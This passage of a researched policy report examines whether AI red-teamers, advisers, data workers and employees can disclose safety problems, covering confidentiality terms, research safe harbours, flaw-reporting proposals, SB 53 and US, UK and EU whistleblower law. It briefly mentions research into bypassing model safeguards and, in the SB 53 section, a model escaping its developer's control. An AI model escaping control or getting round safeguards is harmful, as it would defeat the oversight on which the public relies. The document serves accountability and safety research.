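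She supported a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that might avoid part of the problem. A company would mark some of its public statements, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them. Barnes thought this would suit promises to stop development at a certain level of danger. At the invented company, a tester could add a note to the sentence "we test every model before release" to say that one test had failed and nobody had repeated it. The public would learn that the claim was incomplete without seeing the report. But the company would have to agree to the arrangement, and readers would struggle to check an anonymous note.

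## Can contracted experts and advisers criticise a company they worked for?

Contracted experts can usually criticise an AI company's public conduct, but they generally need its permission to describe what they saw while working for it. This is fairly clear for the people who test OpenAI's models. Companies have published almost no terms for advisers and data workers, so outsiders seldom know whether a particular person is free to speak.

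### Red-teamers and consultants

When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that it would pay members for each project and that they would work under a confidentiality agreement. Their involvement might have to stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI also said that membership would not stop them from publishing their own research. It did not mention a ban on criticism, but the agreement does not appear to be public.

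As under other confidentiality agreements, members could still criticise what OpenAI has published. But a biologist could not reveal that a model had given dangerous answers about pathogens during testing, even after OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI gave more detail in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. It said outside evaluators may publish independent tests of a released model without asking OpenAI. Results of pre-release tests fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI has the final say on what goes into a system card, but it first shows evaluators any summary of their work so they can check the facts. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes high-level summaries of outside tests and also has the final say on their content. METR has negotiated broader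 rights, including the right to disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions.

A tester who finds a flaw before launch could therefore wait, repeat the test on the public product and publish the result. This won't always work, because testers may see versions that are never released. OpenAI gave the evaluators of GPT-5.5 early versions of the model as well as the final candidate, so some of what they saw may never have reached customers. If OpenAI fixed a flaw before launch, publishing it as a fault in the product would be misleading, but the flaw could still be good evidence of how close the company came to releasing a dangerous model.

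Besides the usual reasons for confidentiality, some evaluators want it themselves. OpenAI said in its survey response that the American and British government institutes prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

OpenAI deserves some credit for describing its terms, including in a November 2025 post on outside testing. Much less is known about the terms for consultants. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate parts of its account of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic is working with Accenture, but the terms on which those firms may speak do not appear to be public.

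### Ethics boards and advisory councils

Unlike testers, who see a model, advisers may hear about a company's plans. Some past advisers criticised those plans in public, and how they could do so depended a good deal on how the company had set up the advisory board.

DeepMind Health, which made software for hospitals, appointed a panel of independent reviewers in 2016. The panel had a budget and published a report every year. In 2017, it criticised the lack of clarity in DeepMind's original data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. In 2018, it warned that the company could gain too much monopoly power. The reviewers could say these things without leaking or resigning because public reporting was part of their job. But the panel depended on the company for its existence, and Google's decision later in 2018 to absorb DeepMind Health ended it.

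Google announced the eight members of its external council on AI in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year, followed by a published summary. It dissolved the council a little over a week later, before any report came out. One member had withdrawn within days, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The members never had the chance to review Google's products, so the case offers little evidence about whether they could have criticised those products.

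Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019, its ethics board published a report that advised against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. Axon then paused the project, and the next day nine of the board's twelve members resigned and explained why in a joint public statement.

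Most members of these boards had careers elsewhere, so they did not depend on the position for a living. The nine at Axon also acted together, which made it harder to dismiss their objections as the complaint of one unhappy adviser. But board members can protest by resigning only once, and after they leave they can no longer see what the company does. DeepMind Health's arrangement was better in this respect, because its reviewers could criticise the company and return the following year.

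#### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI formed a council of eight experts in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app, Sora, affect users' emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI does not promise a public report, and its announcement contains no terms on confidentiality or on what members may say.

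The council soon disagreed with OpenAI over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the members unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would almost certainly get around the age limit. One member reportedly said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, the company's age check was mistaking about 12% of underage users for adults.

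The public learned about the warning from the Wall Street Journal, not from the council or OpenAI. OpenAI had kept working on adult mode, but in early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, while saying the feature was still coming. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to prioritise other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay.

The advice may therefore have had some effect, and private advice can be franker than advice written for publication. Some experts may also prefer to persuade a company quietly. However, OpenAI had published the council members' names and described how they helped with its parental controls. Parents could reasonably have concluded from this that independent experts were satisfied with OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT, when the council unanimously opposed this plan.

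Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the council's eight original members, including Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only the other six, with no explanation for the change. People leave advisory roles for many ordinary reasons, but because the council's terms are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether former members are free to explain a departure.

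### Data workers

Data workers label examples, write sample answers and grade a model's output. AI companies often hire them through suppliers, so the workers' contracts are with the suppliers. The confidentiality terms in those contracts do not generally appear to be public.

Some workers have spoken anyway. In January 2023, four people in Kenya who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a supplier called Sama, described the work to TIME magazine. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. Their account doesn't show what their contracts allowed them to say.

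Data workers rarely know how a company decides to launch a model, but they may know how reliable its evidence is. Suppose a system card reports that trained people graded 5,000 of a model's answers for safety. The graders might know that they had thirty seconds for each answer and often guessed. Readers couldn't learn that from the system card, and the company's own safety staff might not know it either.

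### How company reporting policies treat non-employees

A data worker or red-teamer who cannot speak publicly may still be able to report a problem to the company. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers employees, its "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". But in a footnote, OpenAI tells extended workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless the misconduct involves OpenAI employees or there is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate".

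This makes sense for a dispute about pay or a bullying colleague, which the employer has to deal with anyway. It works badly when the complaint is about the supplier itself. For example, if a supplier's manager tells graders to mark answers as safe without reading them, the footnote directs the graders to raise it with the supplier.

Graders may have a way around the footnote, because it belongs to the policy's rules on misconduct and OpenAI has a separate category for AI safety concerns, including gaps in red-teaming and weak safeguards. A grader could argue that the unread answers make a safety test unreliable, and report the problem directly to OpenAI's compliance team or through its anonymous reporting line. But the grader, a temporary worker at another company, would have to know about OpenAI's policy and choose the right category.

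The protections also vary by country. In the European Union, OpenAI extends them to contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and volunteers where EU law requires it. Its additions for India concern only sexual harassment. Contractors' legal protections may differ from what a company promises them.

Anthropic wrote its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly for employees and board members. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that the policy also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wanted clarification on which partners and outside workers the policy covered. Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026.

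OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their protections against retaliation cover contractors, academic partners and suppliers with access to company systems. Meta publishes only a summary of its policy, so outside experts cannot check the details before deciding whether to work for the company.

A promise not to retaliate also protects contracted experts and advisers less than it protects employees. Dismissing an employee is an action that the employee can challenge, but a company can punish a contractor simply by not offering them more work.

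### Pressures outside the contract

OpenAI chooses which members of its network to invite to each project, and a member may work as little as five hours in a year. It also tries to bring new perspectives into later projects, which is sensible because different people find different flaws. But this means a red-teamer who is not invited back cannot know whether an awkward report was the reason.

Organisations can depend on repeat work too. In its survey answers, OpenAI named METR and the American and British government institutes as evaluators with no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency. It listed Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular only as having no governance ties. This does not show that the three have softened any findings. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators. It says that they deserve fair compensation and that the payments do not depend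 on their conclusions.

Access can matter as much as money, because a researcher with early access to a model can publish before anyone else. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programs. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. Researchers also had a reason to study milder problems, since a company might react badly to work on more dangerous ones. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is informal. It comes from conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and leaves out anyone who had already given up on such research.

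Advisers may have little money at stake but still value being consulted. A seat on a council can help an academic influence a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and public criticism could end that influence. An adviser might reasonably decide that privately persuading OpenAI to make one change to ChatGPT matters more than criticising the company in a newspaper.

Even directors, who have formal power over a company, can face this kind of pressure. Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman had earlier rebuked her for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). An adviser whom the company can replace has reason to expect worse for similar criticism.

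These pressures are weaker for someone like a professor with a permanent job, who can afford to lose a few hours of paid testing. Companies also have some reason to tolerate critics, because praise from testers who never find fault is unconvincing.

### A safe harbour for independent testing

Researchers who test a released model without a contract have no duty to keep the company's internal affairs confidential, but the company's terms of service may forbid some of their tests. For example, to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they usually have to ask it to. If they break the terms, the company can close their accounts or sue.

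Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

They proposed that companies make two promises, which they call a legal and a technical safe harbour.

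| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the researcher | A lawsuit under computer-hacking or copyright law, or for breaking the terms of service | A suspended account |
| What the company promises | Not to sue or threaten to sue over good-faith research | To make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research |
| Supporting steps | It tells others that the research was in good faith if someone else sues | Independent review of applications for access, a transparent appeals process, and restored accounts after a mistake |

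In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company could fix it.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal who used a model for a real attack would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher, because the protection would apply only to people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. But a company cannot wait for a court while someone appears to be building a weapon, so for account suspensions they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The promises would cover only civil claims, since a company cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

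In 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide what counted as good faith, so researchers had to rely on the judgement of the company they might embarrass. Longpre and colleagues considered giving up this discretion the most important condition for companies to meet in a legal safe harbour.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. A safe harbour would also help former red-teamers who want to repeat a test on the public version of a model, but it would not release them from a confidentiality agreement about the original test.

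#### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers, addressed what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reports, so that companies could reproduce and rank flaws more easily. Companies would also run disclosure programmes that covered much more than conventional security bugs and included a legal safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who reports it to only one developer leaves the others exposed.

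#### Which companies have adopted the proposals

No leading AI developer appears to have adopted either proposal in full, though some have adopted parts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluation.

| Company | Closest step | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extended its safe harbour in 2024 to "academic model safety research", after reading a draft of the proposal | Which research qualifies |
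| Anthropic | Takes outside reports of security flaws, jailbreaks and other safety issues, and pays for some of them | Whether it would protect all good-faith safety research, and who would decide |
| Meta | Offers rewards for flaws that include some catastrophic risks | In 2024, its safe harbour covered only security research, at its sole discretion |

Anthropic receives these reports through a web form, an email address and reward programmes, including one for flaws in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw or tricking staff into giving them access. The company also asks researchers to give it notice before publishing a flaw, though it supports their right to publish and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. This arrangement is close to the 90-day delay that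 Longpre and colleagues proposed.

HackerOne runs programmes through which companies reward outsiders for finding flaws. In January 2026, it launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or produce unintended outputs. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. HackerOne also recommends that companies not decide alone what counts as good faith, and not withdraw protection retroactively. It cites the 2025 proposal among the recommendations behind its framework.

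Companies choose whether to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour, and they still decide which of their products researchers may test. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had signed up, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic already runs its reward programmes through HackerOne, where a company can turn on the safe harbour in a programme's settings.

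## When does the law protect someone who speaks out?

In California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, the law generally protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or within the company. Contractors and outside evaluators get much less protection. The state's whistleblower statutes don't stop a company from firing someone who takes the same information to a journalist or an outside safety group. British and European laws cover more people and, under certain conditions, disclosures to the press.

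Most whistleblower laws depend on three tests:

- who is speaking, for example an employee or a consultant
- what the information is about, such as a crime or a danger to the public
- who receives it, such as a regulator, a manager or a reporter

A disclosure normally has to pass all three tests, so a true and important warning can go unprotected because it came from a consultant or went to a newspaper. Even a protected whistleblower may lose their job first and get a remedy later. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get their job back.

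### California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024), but is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong. The report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

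The law does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for revealing trade secrets, and an AI company could argue that much of its safety evidence is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act offers partial protection in these cases. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

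#### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53 created new legal duties for AI developers, and any employee can report a breach of them under the general law. A large developer now breaks state law if it ignores its own published framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects employees who correct such statements for the first time, but only if they do so by telling the authorities.

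The wording of a framework therefore affects what employees can safely report, because a vague promise gives them no clear breach to point to. Companies might respond by promising less. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, raised a related concern that protecting only reports of company policy breaches would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

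SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Such incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model and harm caused by the theft of model weights. The definition could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

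A covered employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
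- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophe or report a breach of the law's other duties before anyone gets hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* understates this by describing the law as protecting people only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe.

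The article's criticism of who the law covers is more persuasive. Early drafts of SB 53 included contractors, board members and corporate officers, but lawmakers removed them in September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, arguing that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly and that companies had a legitimate interest in guarding their trade secrets. But the law protects only reports made inside the company or to officials, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Covering contractors on the same terms would not have allowed them to give secrets to a competitor.

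#### Proving retaliation

Under SB 53, a covered employee must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. If a developer dismissed a tester a month after they made a report, a manager's recollection that the tester's work was poor might not meet that standard.

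An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The general law's civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. That is trivial for a large developer, which by definition has annual revenue above $500 million, so damages probably deter it more.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company worked out who they were and retaliated.

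### One finding, four people

Suppose the invented company is a large developer in California. It states in its system card that it completed every cyberattack test in its framework, although one test crashed and nobody reran it. Four people know this, and each reasonably believes that the company broke SB 53 by publishing a false statement. The table shows whether California's whistleblower statutes would protect each of them from retaliation by the company.

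| Who speaks | To the attorney general | To the company | To an outside safety group | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes, if they tell a manager or someone who can investigate | No | No |
| Former employee | Unclear if they first report after leaving | Unclear if they first report after leaving | No | No |
| Contractor | Usually not, but possibly if a staffing supplier employs them | Usually not, but possibly if a staffing supplier employs them | No | No |
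| Outside evaluator | No | No | No | No |

The former employee's position is unclear because both statutes refer to an "employee". If they reported the crash before leaving, the general law bars a new employer from punishing them for it. If they report it afterwards, the main danger is that the old company will sue them. The federal immunity would help against a trade secrets claim, but not necessarily against a breach of contract claim.

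A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really an employee. Workers who come through a supplier may have a better argument, because section 1102.5 also applies to some businesses that use another firm's workers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider checking their contractors' practices for a similar reason in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

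An evaluator at an outside organisation works for that organisation, so the general law may protect them from their own employer, but it would not stop the AI company from ending the organisation's access. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but being allowed to report does not by itself protect them from the consequences.

These answers cover only the whistleblower statutes. Courts in many states also recognise claims by employees whose dismissal violates a clear public policy, but it is hard to predict when these claims will succeed.

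### US federal law

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food, but none for AI. Securities law may be the most useful existing federal law for AI employees, and it applies if a company misleads its investors. If the invented company told investors that it had completed all its safety tests, the crashed test could become evidence for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

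SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive financial rewards for whistleblowing. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clause had no exception for reports to the SEC.

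OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

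The SEC often brings cases over the wording of agreements alone, so the complaint did not depend on whether OpenAI's models were dangerous or whether the company had sued anyone. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC. A company could comply by adding an exception for such communication and still forbid former staff to criticise it in public.

Federal law can also leave people unprotected if they raise a concern internally first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an executive reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded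 securities. An employee of a privately held AI company who followed the usual advice to tell a manager first could therefore be left without a federal claim, although California law might still help.

### When a contract can still silence someone

American courts usually enforce the contracts that adults sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower because enforcing it would harm the public, but nobody can be sure in advance that a court will refuse.

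California's general law bars an employer from having a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but does not mention individual contracts. SB 53 does cover contracts, and prohibits a frontier developer from making one that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of law to the recipients named in the statutes. SB 53 does not clearly address former employees, a gap that matters because OpenAI imposed its agreement on departing staff.

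A separate California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, restricts non-disparagement clauses that would keep employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. It covers more than reports to officials. But lawmakers were mainly concerned with conduct such as harassment and discrimination, and a court might not treat a skipped safety test as an unlawful act "in the workplace".

None of these laws clearly protects a former employee who writes only "I think this company is reckless," because that opinion reports no violation or specific danger. Ordinary contract law mostly determines whether a company can enforce contract clauses that ban such statements, so companies' decisions to drop those clauses matter even where whistleblower law is strong.

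### The United Kingdom

Britain's rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. They protect "workers", including former employees, most agency staff and some contractors, but usually not someone who runs an independent business. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to the health or safety of even one person, so the worker does not have to identify a broken law.

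British law most readily protects disclosures made to an employer, a legal adviser or a regulator on a list of "prescribed persons". The list includes regulators for matters such as data protection and workplace safety, but Britain has no single regulator for advanced AI, so a tester might struggle to find the right one.

A worker can also go to a journalist or an outside group, under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Normally, the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. For an exceptionally serious failure, the worker can skip that step. A tribunal will consider who received the information, so it might be more willing to protect a worker who reports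 confidentially to a qualified safety group than one who posts a full set of test results online.

Section 43J of the Act voids a contract term insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. This limits the lifetime ban in some Google DeepMind contracts. Google could not use the ban to stop a London engineer from telling a regulator about a dangerous model, if the report met the Act's conditions. But the Act protects disclosures of information, not criticism in general. If an engineer only condemned Google's military contracts, using facts already in the newspapers, they would have a weaker case and the ban might be enforceable.

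### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers an unusually wide group, including former employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and people who work for suppliers. An evaluator who learned about the crashed test through a contract with the company would probably qualify. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report.

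The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in particular fields, and since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to breaches of that Act. A person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it, so they don't have to be right about every legal question. This helps people who report problems in AI, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to accidents during testing.

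People can report internally or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people send evidence anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. The directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but would probably find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

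The directive protects disclosures to the public in three main situations:

- the person told the authorities, and they took no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or be unlikely to work

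The directive's preamble mentions the media and civil society organisations as possible recipients of a public disclosure. It is less clear whether a private message to one safety group counts, because the directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain. A company cannot remove any of these rights by contract.

### Danger that breaks no law

AI can become dangerous faster than legislators can write rules for it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misrepresents the test results and launches the model.

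SB 53 now probably protects an employee of a large developer who reports the misrepresentation. But if the company described the results accurately and launched anyway, the danger would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because the damage is far below $1 billion and a human attacker would be directing the model. An employee who reported it to the attorney general might have no protection, even if they worked on the safety team. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the rule also appears to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

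The law may also fail to protect people who report gradual harms. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who discloses that a chatbot can make users emotionally attached to it and contribute to psychotic episodes. SB 53 would be unlikely to protect that employee, though these effects are plainly a danger to public health.

Other laws already use a lower threshold. Illinois protects employees who in good faith report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York has a similar standard. The main objection is that "danger" is vaguer than "violation", so a company may face reports based on speculation. Requiring the danger to be specific reduces that problem, and a government office can decline to act on weak reports.

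### Telling an outside safety group or the press

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they tell the government or someone inside the company, but not when they tell private third parties or the press. He was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. He knew of no law that protected disclosure to outside safety organisations, and thought "it probably shouldn't be" protected. He took no position on whether the dismissals were right.

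His earlier work with Mackenzie Arnold suggests possible reasons for this view. A law that protected every disclosure could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable secrets to a competitor. Details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. Officials can receive the same information confidentially, but a safety group may have no secure systems and no legal duty to keep it secret.

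The best opposing argument is that telling the government may achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI itself notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has an established responsibility for these risks. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on covered employees' disclosures, but the public will not see the disclosures themselves. An outside group may understand the evidence better than officials do, and may be able to warn other developers or persuade legislators to act.

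Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblower protection can counterbalance trade secrecy when the state is reluctant to regulate. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements to reveal how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. His disclosures to the press prompted several federal inquiries.

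This argument is stronger for a second disclosure than for a first. If an employee has told the attorney general about a serious danger and heard nothing for months, it is hard to see why the law should protect them only if they say nothing more. California could follow the British and European approach and protect a limited disclosure at that point, without protecting someone who publishes model weights or instructions for an attack. The drawback is that an employee might learn only after losing their job whether a judge considered the disclosure reasonable.

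### Bills in Congress

Several bills would fill some of these gaps, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do for whistleblowers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect AI employees who report lawbreaking, serious security flaws or a "substantial and specific" danger | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Provide nearly identical protection and extend it to contractors | Introduced in June 2026 |
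| Great American AI Act | Include its own whistleblower protections in a much broader AI law | Bipartisan draft |
| FTC Whistleblower Act | Protect current and former employees who report consumer-protection or antitrust violations to the Federal Trade Commission, and offer incentives to report | Introduced on October 9, 2026 |

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. According to the announcement reproduced by Capitol Releases, it would cover current and former employees, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with back pay and damages. Company contracts could not waive these rights. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called it the strongest of the AI proposals. They thought its protections were most likely to get a vote as part of the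 defence bill, because Congress has to pass that bill every year.

The Act would extend protection to employees who report a dangerous but lawful launch to the government, but not to those who tell a newspaper or a safety group, because it covers only internal reports and disclosures to appropriate officials. Bullock and Arnold add that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

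The FTC bill covers a narrower subject but could still matter for AI, since a company that deceives customers about safety may break consumer-protection law. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) notes that the FTC has no comprehensive programme to protect and reward whistleblowers.

Bills on other subjects could also help protect people who speak out. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). California's general law protects employees who report violations of federal as well as state law, so it would also cover those who report violations of any new federal duty.

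## What do the companies' own reporting channels promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise staff an anonymous way to report safety concerns and protection from retaliation. Neither published policy lets staff appeal the outcome of a report, and neither company publishes regular figures on what happens to reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies, so outsiders know their procedures mostly from codes of conduct and survey answers.

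### A safety concern at OpenAI

Suppose the tester who knew about the crashed cyberattack test worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's safety framework required the test. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to raise such problems first in ordinary launch discussions, because judging them can take a lot of context. The tester could also go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Compliance manages the line and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify them, but the content of a report could still identify the tester if few people knew about the crash.

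What happens next depends on whether OpenAI treats the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Breaking a law on AI, or intentionally breaking an OpenAI policy on AI safety | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, or weak safeguards |
| Main question | Did someone break a law or a policy? | Are the right people making the decision, with enough information? |
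| Process | An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved | Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts |
| Who else may hear of it | The appropriate manager, and the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Timing | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days and give an update within 30 days | No deadline, but Compliance says when the review is over |

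OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". If executives knew about the crash and accepted the risk, Compliance could close the matter without deciding whether they were right to accept it. Compliance could also send the concern to the board's committee, but the tester has no right to require this. The Safety Advisory Group might be the best recipient if it had never heard about the crash, but a poor one if it had known and still recommended the launch.

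OpenAI uses the lighter process because people can disagree about AI safety in good faith. An engineer who chose a threshold that a colleague thinks is too high has not necessarily done anything wrong, and colleagues might argue less openly if every disagreement could lead to an investigation. But some safety concerns involve disputed facts. If the tester's manager denied that the test had crashed, somebody would need to check the logs, and OpenAI's promise to gather documents covers only misconduct cases.

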